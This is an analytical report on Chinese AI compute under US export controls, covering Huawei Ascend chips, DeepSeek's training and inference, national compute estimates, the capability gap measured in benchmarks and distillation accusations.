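Other companies report training on Chinese chips but give less detail. iFlytek, a speech-technology company, says it trains its Spark language models on Huawei's Ascend chips. The start-up Zhipu said in January 2026 that it had trained GLM-Image, a fairly small image generator, entirely on Huawei hardware.

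*Every FLOP Counts* (2025) describes how Ant Group's Ling team trained a 290-billion-parameter model on several kinds of chip. Ant calculated that training on a trillion tokens cost 5.1 million yuan on lower-specification hardware and 6.35 million on high-performance chips, a saving of about 20%. The paper is good evidence that a company can train on mixed hardware, but it is weak evidence about Huawei's Ascend chips because it doesn't name the chips Ant used.

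DeepSeek's reported failure to train a model on Huawei's chips is the main evidence that they have not replaced Nvidia's for training. According to the Financial Times, the run failed even though Huawei had sent engineers to help, and DeepSeek used Ascend chips only for inference. Patel and colleagues wrote a month later that Huawei chips had delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model, which is a weaker claim but consistent with the newspaper's account. DeepSeek has not published its own account of what happened.

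Both results can be true because Huawei designed Pangu around the chip and its own chip engineers could fix problems, whereas DeepSeek's method was built for Nvidia's hardware. Faults also disrupt training more than inference, since a single fault can stop a whole training run, while an operator serving users can send their requests to another server.

No public evidence shows that DeepSeek has since trained a leading model on Ascends. *DeepSeek-V4* does not name the chips used for the main training run, and the unnamed US official who spoke to Reuters said they were Blackwells. When V4 came out in April 2026, SCMP, the Hong Kong newspaper, wrote that the most advanced Chinese models still relied on American chips for training.

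### The software problem

Developers who switch from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's Ascends also have to switch software. Engineers have written and tested AI code for Nvidia's software, CUDA, for almost 20 years. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, translates models written in common frameworks such as PyTorch into instructions for Ascends. Zuo and colleagues say this translation makes it almost effortless to move existing work to Ascends.

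A large model whose code has been translated from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's Ascend may still run slowly, because its speed depends on kernels, short programs that engineers tune by hand for one type of chip. An Ascend has separate cores for multiplying matrices and for other arithmetic, so engineers must divide a kernel's work differently than on Nvidia's chips. DeepSeek had tailored V3 to Nvidia's chips more than most developers had, by writing some of its communication code in Nvidia's low-level language.

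AMD's experience with DeepSeek V4 shows how much kernels matter. On V4's release day, AMD's MI355X chip produced only one or two tokens per second per user. Less than a month later, its throughput was over 100 times as high on the same hardware, according to Shan and colleagues. Most of the gain came from replacing generic code with tuned kernels.

Huawei had DeepSeek's V4 working well on its chips on the first day, and DeepSeek served part of its own traffic on Huawei's Ascend chips from then on. Shan and colleagues say the only software systems ready for V4 were Huawei's CANN and Nvidia's CUDA. Only CUDA had been ready when V3 and R1 came out. Chips from China's Cambricon also supported V4 from its release, according to TrendForce (2026).

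The two companies have since worked together more closely. On 30 September DeepSeek released Ascend versions of its main kernel and communication libraries. In October, The Information's *How DeepSeek Is Shaping Huawei’s AI Chips* reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that DeepSeek was helping to shape the design of future chips. The 950 already has a separate engine for moving data between chips, a feature DeepSeek had asked chipmakers for in its V3 report.

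Most of this work concerns inference. For training, Huawei also needs software that calculates corrections, coordinates thousands of chips and recovers from faults.

### DeepSeek's live traffic

On 1 December 2026, DeepSeek published DeepInfer, the code it uses to run V4.1 Flash on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips. It said the system was already handling substantial live traffic, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). DeepSeek did not say what share of its traffic that was. In September 2025, SemiAnalysis said most of DeepSeek's inference still ran on Western hardware.

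Over two hours, requests averaged about 98,000 tokens. Half of the users waited 277 milliseconds or less for the first token, and each answer then arrived at about 138 tokens per second.

The 277-millisecond wait is short largely because of caching. V4.1 Flash uses 8 billion parameters to process each token, so processing 98,000 tokens from scratch takes about 1.6 × 10¹⁵ operations, or at least 1.6 seconds on a single 950. In most cases DeepSeek had already processed nearly all of the text in an earlier request. This is normal for agents, which resend the same growing text with each request, but it makes the wait a poor measure of how fast an Ascend processes new text.

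DeepSeek also published a comparison with a competing chip that it did not name. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek直击核心，交出了国产芯片最需要的命脉* (2026), an article by the Chinese news site Phoenix, infers from the hardware requirements that the chip was an Nvidia Blackwell. The figures below are from 中财网's *DeepSeek昇腾推理规模化落地 国产AI算力商业化提速* (2026).

| Measure | 950DT as a share of the rival |
|---|---|
| Speed for a single user, lightly loaded | 94% |
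| Total output when generating text | 42% |
| Total output when reading prompts | 33% |

A single user would hardly notice the difference between an Ascend and the rival chip, but an operator serving many users would need 2.4 Ascends to match one rival chip at generating text and three to match it at processing prompts. If the rival was Nvidia's B200, the Ascend processed prompts faster than its specifications suggest, since its 8-bit speed is only about 22% of the B200's. DeepSeek took the rival chip's results from public benchmarks and may have tuned its own code more thoroughly than the testers tuned theirs.

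Ascends can still be economic for inference despite the gap. DeepSeek calculated that each 950DT brought in about 118 yuan ($16) of revenue an hour at its off-peak prices. That figure assumes steady demand and doesn't subtract costs, but even a chip in a smuggled B200 server cost only about $1.60 an hour at 2025 prices, before electricity and repairs. An operator with steady demand therefore has good reason to run every Ascend it can get.

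Ascends can also help with training indirectly. Analysts cited in 中财网's *昇腾+DeepSeek实现推理平权 国产AI算力商业化提速* (2026) expect companies to move inference to Ascends and keep their Nvidia chips for developing models. A company short of Nvidia chips would gain training capacity this way without solving the problems that DeepSeek reportedly had in 2025.

Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's hardware and software by 2028, or even 2027. The trend since V4's release makes that plausible for inference, if Huawei can get enough memory. For training it remains a forecast, and the 950DT, which Huawei designed partly for training, is only now becoming available in quantity.

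## How short of computing power were Chinese developers?

At the end of 2025 China had roughly 1.9 million H100e of AI computing power, if Epoch AI's smuggling estimate is about right. That was around 9% of the world's stock, and only slightly more than the 1.7 million H100e that Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI chip users explorer* estimates OpenAI had in 2025. Chinese companies also rented about a million H100e abroad, which most national totals leave out.

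### National totals

Researchers estimate these totals from lists of known data centres, chip sales or customs records. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) used the first method in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, collecting public information on about 500 large systems. In early 2025, the United States had about 75% of these systems' combined performance and China 15%. The list covered only 10–20% of the world's capacity, so those shares hold worldwide only if Chinese and American owners are similarly open about their systems. Pilz and colleagues think the distribution is broadly representative. The Federal Reserve (2026), which used Epoch AI's data on such systems, treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds because they include only verified systems.

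The other two methods give China a smaller share. Epoch AI estimates from customs records and production data that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China made itself. Epoch AI also estimated from sales data that Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025, and that their share had been falling. That figure left out smuggled chips, which would add about 3 percentage points and bring it close to the customs estimate.

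The table splits the Chinese total by source.

| Source | H100e | How the figure is obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's chips | about 750,000 | Estimated shipments in 2024 and 2025, times the speed of each chip |
| Lawful Nvidia imports | about 450,000 | What remains of Epoch AI's total for lawful and Chinese chips |
| Smuggled chips | 660,000 (290,000–1.6 million) | Court cases, press reports and counts of sellers |
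| Rented abroad | 1.03 million (600,000–1.8 million) | Known projects, scaled up for undiscovered ones |

The first figure uses the shipment estimates of Patel and colleagues. The second is the least reliable because it is a remainder, so it is affected by errors in the first and includes any chips from smaller Chinese makers. About half of it has firmer support from Epoch AI, which calculates that China imported almost $18 billion of H20s, or about 220,000 H100e, before the April 2025 restriction. The rental figure is from 2026, so adding it to the others slightly overstates the total for the end of 2025.

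Counting rentals considerably narrows the American lead in computing power. King cites a world total of about 20 million H100e sold since 2022. If 72% of that went to the United States, the country had about eight times as much as China had on its own soil, but only five times as much as Chinese companies could use, including rentals. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) puts the American lead at nine to one.

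Official Chinese figures are lower. Tao (2025) reports in *China's AI compute centers* that China announced a computing capacity of 788 quintillion 16-bit operations per second in June 2025, which equals about 800,000 H100s. The market researcher IDC expected the equivalent of 1.05 million H100s by the end of that year. IDC's forecast is close to the 1.2 million H100e that Epoch AI's figures imply for lawful and Chinese chips, and far below the total that includes smuggled chips. Either the official count misses most smuggled chips, whose owners have reasons not to report them, or the smuggling estimate is too high.

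The gap has probably widened in 2026. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia this year, so Huawei's output alone can't maintain a 9% share of the world's stock. That output is limited mainly by the supply of high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026.

Renting chips could have made up part of the difference. *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (ServerNews, 2026) relays a forecast that Chinese companies would rent the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s by the end of 2027, up from 1 million in 2026. But the forecast appeared three weeks before the United States restricted large rentals. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Washington and the American laboratories acted against smuggled chips, rented chips and the use of American models' outputs for training, all in November.

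### Horinger and Colossus 2

China's computing power is also spread over smaller sites. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the country's largest, with about 81,000 H100e. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world, has roughly 1.1 million H100e, about 14 times as much. That is nearly equal to the combined computing power of all the lawfully imported and Chinese-made chips in China at the end of 2025.

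*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) derives the Horinger figure from satellite images. The number and size of the cooling units on a roof limit how much heat the servers inside can give off, and therefore how much power they can use. Four densely cooled buildings could supply 286 megawatts to servers, and three of them appeared to be running. Cottier and Bye assumed that Huawei had filled the racks with the chips it was selling about four months before each building opened, which gave an estimate of 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs.

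The images are good evidence of the buildings' size but don't show which chips are inside, so the 90% range is wide, at 36,000 to 141,000 H100e. Even the top of the range is about an eighth of Colossus 2. Cottier and Bye searched for larger Chinese sites and found only two likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

In August 2024, the world's largest AI data centre had computing power equivalent to about 80,000 Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI. Huawei's Horinger data centre reached that size two years later, but by then the size of the largest data centre had been doubling every seven months. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s by early 2028.

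The size of a single site matters mainly for training, because chips that constantly exchange data work best on one campus. Inference can be divided more easily among small data centres, because each one that can hold the model can answer users on its own. The national total of computing power is therefore the better measure for inference.

Still, no Chinese model with published figures seems to have needed a site as large as Horinger. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's main training run took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations. If Horinger's chips achieved 15% of their 16-bit peak, as Huawei's chips did in the Pangu run, they could complete that run in about nine days. But Cottier and Bye think the campus serves many users, so a single developer is unlikely to get all of it.

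A developer also needs chips for the experiments that precede a final training run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about half its computing power in 2025, equivalent to some 850,000 H100s, for research and training. In January 2025, SemiAnalysis attributed 50,000 Hopper chips to DeepSeek, but most were H20s, so together they equaled only about 25,000 H100s. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 386,000 H100s in 2024.

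### Spending, and how much of the gap is choice

Chinese companies spend far less on AI infrastructure than American ones. According to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone, and Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned $650 billion for 2026. The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that ByteDance planned to spend 160 billion yuan ($23 billion) in 2026. Tencent spent about 77 billion yuan ($11 billion) in 2024. The three Chinese companies' budgets add up to roughly $50 billion a year, about a thirteenth of what the four American companies planned, although the figures come from different years.

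The same money also buys less computing power in China. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of Horinger at $6.4 billion, or $79,000 per H100e. Pilz and colleagues estimate that the hardware for xAI's first Colossus cost $7 billion for 200,000 chips, or $35,000 each. The comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat, because Horinger's cost seems to include the buildings.

The spending gap partly reflects limits on what the companies could buy. Tencent told investors in November 2025 that it would spend less that year than planned because of the supply of AI chips. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent also ordered weaker RTX Pro 5500 cards. At list prices, the order would take up most of their combined budget for a year, which suggests they needed more computing power than they had.

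Low revenue also limits how much computing power Chinese developers can buy. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. A start-up with so little income could not match American spending even if Nvidia could sell it any chip. In written testimony to the House China committee, Kyle Chan argued that China is concentrating on efficient models, wide adoption and AI in physical machines rather than on the largest possible models. He attributed this partly to Beijing's priorities and partly to limited access to computing power and capital.

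Beijing has made the shortage worse by discouraging purchases of the H20 and delaying purchases of the H200. That was the government's choice, and the companies kept trying to buy the chips. Supply probably limited the three largest companies more than money did, but the two limits are hard to separate for start-ups.

### What the developers said

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, made the best-known statement about the shortage in a July 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr. Asked about financing, he said that money had never been the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". DeepSeek was then little known outside the industry and not looking for investors, so he had little obvious reason to exaggerate.

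DeepSeek's engineers wrote in their December 2025 report on V3.2 that the model knew less about the world than the leading closed models because it had used less computation in training. The explanation is plausible, since a model generally learns more facts from more training, though engineers may prefer to blame limited computing power rather than their methods.

Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors in November 2025 that the company could not install servers as fast as customers' orders were growing. The remark suited Alibaba, because it presented a limit on sales as a sign of strong demand. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, said at a conference in Beijing that serving customers took up most of the company's computing power, while OpenAI could devote a great deal to research. eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*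 (2026) describes Chinese technology leaders as tempering expectations that month.

Tencent's statements about its chip supply differ but can all be true. In May 2025 its president, Martin Lau, said the company had enough high-end chips to train several more generations of models. In November 2025 Tencent said a chip shortage was limiting its cloud sales, but that it had enough for its own use. A year later Lau warned that the new American restrictions would slow the next Chinese models. Tencent had stockpiled chips, gave its own products priority over cloud customers, and later faced the loss of rented capacity abroad. Lau also had a reason to reassure shareholders in 2025, so "enough" may have meant enough to avoid a crisis.

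Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reports that in August 2025 a Huawei executive said Chinese chip companies had largely overcome the American limits on computing power. Huawei benefits from this claim because it sells an alternative to American chips, and the estimates of its output do not support it.

Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether this is technically plausible. If the accelerators were as fast as 910Cs, the cluster would have about 38,000 H100e, nearly half as much as Horinger. Meituan, which is not usually listed among AI leaders, would then have assembled far more computing power than DeepSeek used to train V3.

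Complaints of a shortage do not by themselves show that export controls caused it. Microsoft told investors in October 2025 that it expected to remain short of capacity, in a year when it spent $80 billion. But an American company short of chips is usually waiting for a delivery, while a Chinese company may have no lawful way to order the same chip.

### Suspended services and idle data centres

Companies also turned away business, which is stronger evidence than their statements because it costs them money. On 6 February 2025, two weeks after R1 made it famous, DeepSeek stopped letting developers add credit to their accounts, citing a shortage of servers. It let them add credit again almost three weeks later. It had also limited new registrations in January, but blamed cyberattacks. At the end of February it introduced discounts of up to 75% during nighttime hours in China, which suggests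 that its chips were fully used during the day and partly idle at night.

In January 2026 the start-up Zhipu cut daily sales of its coding subscription to a fifth of their previous level because it lacked computing power. In February it raised the price by at least 30%. DeepSeek's suspension is weak evidence of a lasting shortage, because any fast-growing service can run out of servers for a few weeks. Zhipu's sales cut is better evidence, because it came a year later and rationed a product that customers were paying for.

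Delayed releases are harder to interpret. Patel and colleagues wrote that Huawei's chips delayed DeepSeek's next model in 2025. If so, the problem was chip quality as well as quantity.

Publishing models openly eases the shortage somewhat, because other companies can then run the models and the developer needs no chips to serve those companies' users. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, argues that American chips and cloud services give Chinese models a platform to spread. The shortage therefore affects Chinese developers' income and research more than it affects their models' popularity abroad.

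Reports of idle data centres are the main evidence against a shortage. In March 2025 MIT Technology Review cited Chinese media reports that up to 80% of newly built computing capacity was unused. In July 2025 Reuters reported that many centres were running at 20–30% of capacity and that Beijing was planning a network to sell the surplus. Even Alibaba had dedicated thousands of chips to models that hardly anyone used, until its engineers found a way for models to share them.

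Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, call it "lazy" to assume that China's data centres are empty. They track more than 1,000 facilities with over 24 gigawatts of capacity, compared with 56 gigawatts in the United States. Published estimates of the Chinese total differ by a factor of 15, so a vacancy rate based on one of them may be unreliable. In the new district around Horinger, about 76% of racks are reportedly occupied.

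Empty racks also don't mean that chips are sitting idle. China has more than 40% as much data-centre capacity as the United States but only about an eighth as much AI computing power, so it has plenty of buildings and electricity for the chips it has. At Horinger's rate of about 2 kilowatts per H100e, all the AI chips in China would use less than a fifth of the 24 gigawatts of capacity.

Some of the idle centres do contain chips. Local governments and inexperienced investors built many of these centres in 2023 and 2024, often with small clusters or older processors and far from the cities where users live. A company can't combine 20 such sites into one cluster to train a large model, and an operator that needs quick answers for users in Shanghai may not want servers in a distant province. The centres could take on more non-urgent inference, such as processing documents overnight, if their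 owners adapted the software to their chips.

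## How far behind are Chinese models, and how much of the gap is due to chips?

In the second half of 2026, the best Chinese models were probably about six months behind the best commercially available American models. Published estimates range from a couple of weeks to eight months, mostly because evaluators use different tests. A shortage of chips explains part of the gap, but nobody has measured how much. Chinese developers have partly made up for the shortage, including by training on the outputs of American models.

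### Measuring the gap in months

The longest record of the gap comes from Epoch AI, whose Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) into one score per model. For each day, Epoch takes the best Chinese score to date and counts how long ago an American model first beat it by more than a point. By this method, Chinese models were seven months behind on average from 2023 to the end of 2025. The gap ranged from 4 to 14 months and peaked in May 2024, just before a Chinese model overtook GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. At the end of 2025, the best Chinese models scored about 145. OpenAI's o3 had passed that level in April, so the gap was over eight months.

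Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, had been only four months behind closed models on average since January 2026. This is nearly a comparison of China with the United States, because most leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed.

That improvement is smaller than it looks, because the gap in points had hardly changed. The open-weight models were also 8 points behind, and at the end of 2025 Google's Gemini 3 Pro had led the best Chinese models by about 9 points. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate 8 points would take seven months. The gap in months and the gap in points differ because American scores rise in jumps. A Chinese model released soon after a jump may match the previous American leader, and so be only a few months behind,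 but still score far below the new one. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, prefers to fit smooth lines to both countries' scores and measure the distance between them.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also fits trend lines. To score the models, CAISI (2026) treats them like students taking an exam. Each model has a capability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of solving the task is

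p = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

CAISI finds the values that best fit the results and converts them to a scale on which 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. In its April 2026 evaluation, DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which makes GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task about 14 times as high. On tasks that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

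The gap was shorter for GLM-5.2, which Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) released in June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found it similar to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

According to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 465*, Britain's AI Security Institute found that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind in cybersecurity, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, released in August, was 6 to 7 months behind, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

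Other analysts give the gap as a percentage. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 9% in May and 6% in June, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). It was about 3% by October, according to *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) in China Daily, a state newspaper. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) cites Stanford University's AI Index, which put the gap at 2.7%.

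| Chinese models | Tests | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best models, 2023–2025 | Many benchmarks | 7 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight models, early 2026 | Many benchmarks | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | Five fields | 8 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Four fields | 6 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.3, August 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months | Barry |
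| Best models, autumn 2026 | Model rankings | 3% | China Daily |

### Familiar tests and unseen ones

DeepSeek's V4 Pro matched two-month-old American models in the company's own tests, but in CAISI's tests it matched an American model that was eight months old. The table shows why the estimated gap depends so much on the choice of tests.

| Test | V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics competition (OTIS-AIME) | 97% | 100% |
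| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA) | 90% | 96% |
| Fixing faults in public software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 74% | 81% |
| Abstract puzzles, mostly unpublished (ARC-AGI-2) | 46% | 79% |
| Rewriting programs in another language, unpublished (PortBench) | 44% | 78% |
| Difficult hacking challenges (CTF-Archive) | 32% | 71% |

The models are close on well-known tests and far apart on the two that developers could not easily prepare for. A developer can tune a model for a public test, and the model's training text may include some of the answers. But the hacking challenges are public too, and V4 Pro did worst on them, so difficulty also matters. A test can't show which model is better when both solve nearly every problem.

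Percentage gaps also depend heavily on which tests are used. V4 Pro trails GPT-5.5 by 3% on school mathematics and by 44% on PortBench. The shrinking percentage gap that Bloomberg Intelligence reports may reflect easier tests as much as better Chinese models.

CAISI's estimate also depends on how it chose and weighted its tests. It gives each field equal weight, and in the V4 evaluation abstract reasoning and cybersecurity had only one test each. The three tests with the largest gaps therefore made up half of V4 Pro's result, and other weights could have given a gap well under eight months. But CAISI committed to its tests before it saw the results, which makes its selection more credible than DeepSeek's.

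Z.ai's claims for GLM-5.2 show a similar pattern. The company placed the model's coding ability between that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. In CAISI's tests on PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Opus 4.8 scored 61%.

The dispute was most intense in July, when Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that Arena, a site that compares models, ranked it above Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for building web pages and other user interfaces. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute as concluding that "China has caught up in frontier AI".

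In government tests of hacking skills, however, K3 did far worse than the best American models. The UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities (2026) tested K3 on 41 known weaknesses in the software behind Google's Chrome browser. K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so for 20 of the 41 on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

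These tests cover one field, and a model can be near the top in one field and far behind in another. In *On Kimi K3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz estimates that K3 was at least four months behind overall and probably about six. This is a personal judgement, but it agrees with CAISI's measurement of GLM-5.2 a month earlier.

### Cost, speed and unreleased models

Chinese models compare better on price. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, calculated that K3 cost $0.94 per task on its index, compared with $1.04 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $1.80 for Claude Opus 4.8. However, a low price per token can overstate the saving when a model uses more tokens. CAISI compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a cheaper American model of similar ability, and found that V4 Pro cost between 53% less and 41% more, depending on the test.

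K3 was also slow, taking about 2.5 times as long as Fable 5 on a separate test of longer tasks, according to Artificial Analysis. It needed many steps and wrote a lot of text, and Moonshot's own service delivered the text slowly. A shortage of chips could explain the slow service, but so could a decision to save money by putting more users on each chip.

All these comparisons leave out most models that are not publicly available. One exception is Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected organisations. It scored 57% on the browser test, while GPT-5.5, the best publicly available model in that comparison, scored 41% and GLM-5.2 scored 21%. Including Mythos Preview makes the American lead in hacking much larger. Chinese developers may also have stronger unreleased models, so the gap between the two countries' best internal models is unknown.

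### Where would Chinese models be if chip sales had stayed free?

No econometric study seems to have isolated the effect of the controls on Chinese models. A before-and-after comparison is difficult because Epoch's index starts in January 2023, three months after the first general rule. Researchers also can't observe how Chinese models would have developed without the controls.

The timing of the gap suggests that chips were not its only cause. The gap was longest in early 2024, soon after Chinese developers lost the right to buy the A800 and H800, and it was shorter in most later measurements, even though the rules had become stricter. Chinese companies had started later on models like GPT-4. Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University told China Daily that China was two to three years behind before DeepSeek emerged.

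Stockpiles also delayed the effect of the rules (Moonshot was still using H800s in 2025), and smuggling and rentals then weakened it.

Even if chip sales had been unrestricted, Chinese developers would have had much less money than their American rivals. Beijing's own limits on buying Nvidia's chips added to the shortage. Skilled engineers helped narrow the gap by getting more out of the chips Chinese companies had.

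Estimates of how much of the gap is due to chips depend heavily on assumptions, as a rough calculation shows. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, a figure it labels speculative, and that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking took 4.2 × 10²⁴, about a sixteenth as many. If better methods halve the computation needed for a given score every eight months, a sixteenfold shortage, or four halvings, should have put Kimi K2 Thinking 32 months behind. It was about seven months behind when Moonshot released it in November 2025. Either Chinese developers made up about two years in other ways, or computation matters less than assumed here.

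Unrestricted chip sales could plausibly have doubled the computation available to Chinese developers, since computing power cost about twice as much per H100e at Huawei's Horinger data centre as at xAI's first Colossus. If everything else that helped them catch up had still worked as well, the extra computation would have gained them eight months, enough to close the whole gap.

But much of what helped Chinese companies was learning from models that American companies had already built, and this helps less as a follower gets closer to the leader. The sixteenfold shortage is four doublings, so if it caused the entire observed gap of seven months, each doubling accounted for less than two months. The controls might therefore explain anything from a quarter of the gap to all of it, or less than a quarter if a late start and a lack of money also contributed. The range would move up if Chinese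 companies would have spent more with unrestricted access to chips, as Tencent's complaints about supply suggest.

### Distillation as a substitute for chips

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model many questions or tasks, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This saves computation because the developer doesn't have to generate and check many failed attempts to find good examples. Distillation is a standard way for companies to make small, cheap versions of their own models. The dispute is over companies that distill a competitor's model without permission.

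In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, according to Defense One (2026). The same month, OpenAI told the House China committee that it had seen evidence "indicative of ongoing attempts by DeepSeek to distill frontier models", including by new and disguised methods. The White House also warned about Chinese distillation in April.

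The accusations come from competitors with a commercial interest in making them, and Anthropic based its numbers on its own account records. Those records are good evidence that the exchanges took place, but they don't show how much the resulting text improved any Chinese model.

DeepSeek had addressed an earlier version of the accusation in its 2025 *Nature* article. It wrote that web pages in its training text contained answers from OpenAI's models, but that it had not deliberately included such answers. DeepSeek published the article before the 2026 accusations, so it is not a response to them.

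*America's “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026), from Fudan University in Shanghai, defends distillation more generally as a "widely accepted industry technique" that American companies have recast as theft and a security threat. Distillation is common, but this defence does not address the fraudulent accounts.

The reported volume was too small to replace the main stage of training. Even if each of the 16 million exchanges contained 20,000 tokens, a generous estimate, the total would be 320 billion tokens, about 1% of the text DeepSeek used to train V4-Pro. Distilled answers are much more useful in post-training, the later stage in which a model learns to reason, follow instructions and use tools, because that stage needs less text and depends more on good examples. Undetected exchanges and copying from other companies would raise the total.

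Mowshowitz's assessment of K3 fits this account. He thinks the model is somewhat distilled, and that Moonshot is closer to the Americans in post-training than in the main stage of training. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may also explain K3's weakness at hacking. This may be because American models often refuse to write attack code, which would leave a competitor fewer examples to copy. Such refusals can't be the only reason Chinese models are uneven, because GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro also did badly at rewriting ordinary programs, which American models do willingly.

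CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) lists distillation as one of three ways Chinese developers try to get around their shortage of computing power. If distillation has worked, then without it the controls would have left Chinese models further behind than they are today. It helps less as developers catch up with the leading models, because they need a stronger model to copy.

### Did the controls work?

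David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, calls computing power China's main chokepoint in AI, but says the US government has enforced the controls poorly. Just Security, a law and policy journal, attributes the seven-month gap partly to America's advantage in computing power.

The chip shortage is well documented, but its effect on Chinese models is less clear. The gap did not grow as China's share of the world's computing power fell, which suggests that chips alone do not determine it. The best evidence that the shortage has a substantial effect comes from the main stage of training, for which distillation is a poor substitute. DeepSeek attributed V3.2's narrower world knowledge to a lack of computation at that stage, and Mowshowitz thinks K3 lags most there too.

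Leakage weakened the controls considerably but did not defeat them. If the central estimates are right, smuggled and rented chips supplied almost 60% of the computing power available to Chinese companies, which would have had only the other 40% without leaks. That is strong evidence for critics who say the controls failed, but even with the leaks, the United States had about five times as much computing power as Chinese companies did. The rentals were mostly lawful, so they were a gap in the rules rather than a failure to enforce them.

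Others argue that the controls backfired by forcing Chinese engineers to become more efficient. Analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence contrast American laboratories that rely on plentiful Nvidia chips with leaner Chinese ones. To test this claim, the table compares Chinese laboratories with those that could buy any chip they wanted, using Epoch AI's estimates of training compute and its capability scores.

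| Model | Released | Training operations | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 139 |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 139 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking (Alibaba) | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 145 |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | 140 |

DeepSeek's R1 far outscored GPT-4 with a fifth of the computation. OpenAI had no trouble buying chips, and its gpt-oss-120b did the same with about a quarter of the computation. Large gains in efficiency were clearly possible without the pressure of export controls. Other developers not subject to the controls, such as Arcee in the United States and SK Telecom in South Korea, also adopted many of the methods that made DeepSeek-V3 cheap to train.

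Some of the evidence favours the Chinese laboratories. R1 appeared seven months before OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and Alibaba's model scored almost six points higher than gpt-oss-120b with the same amount of computation. Grok 3 needed almost 90 times as much computation as R1 for a similar score, which suggests that a company with plenty of chips has less reason to economise. But OpenAI gave gpt-oss-120b away, so it may not contain the company's best methods. R1 also reasons at length before it answers, unlike the tested version of Grok 3, and distillation or familiar test questions may have raised Alibaba's score. Scarcity probably made Chinese developers adopt efficient methods sooner, but it is unlikely to have produced most of the gains.

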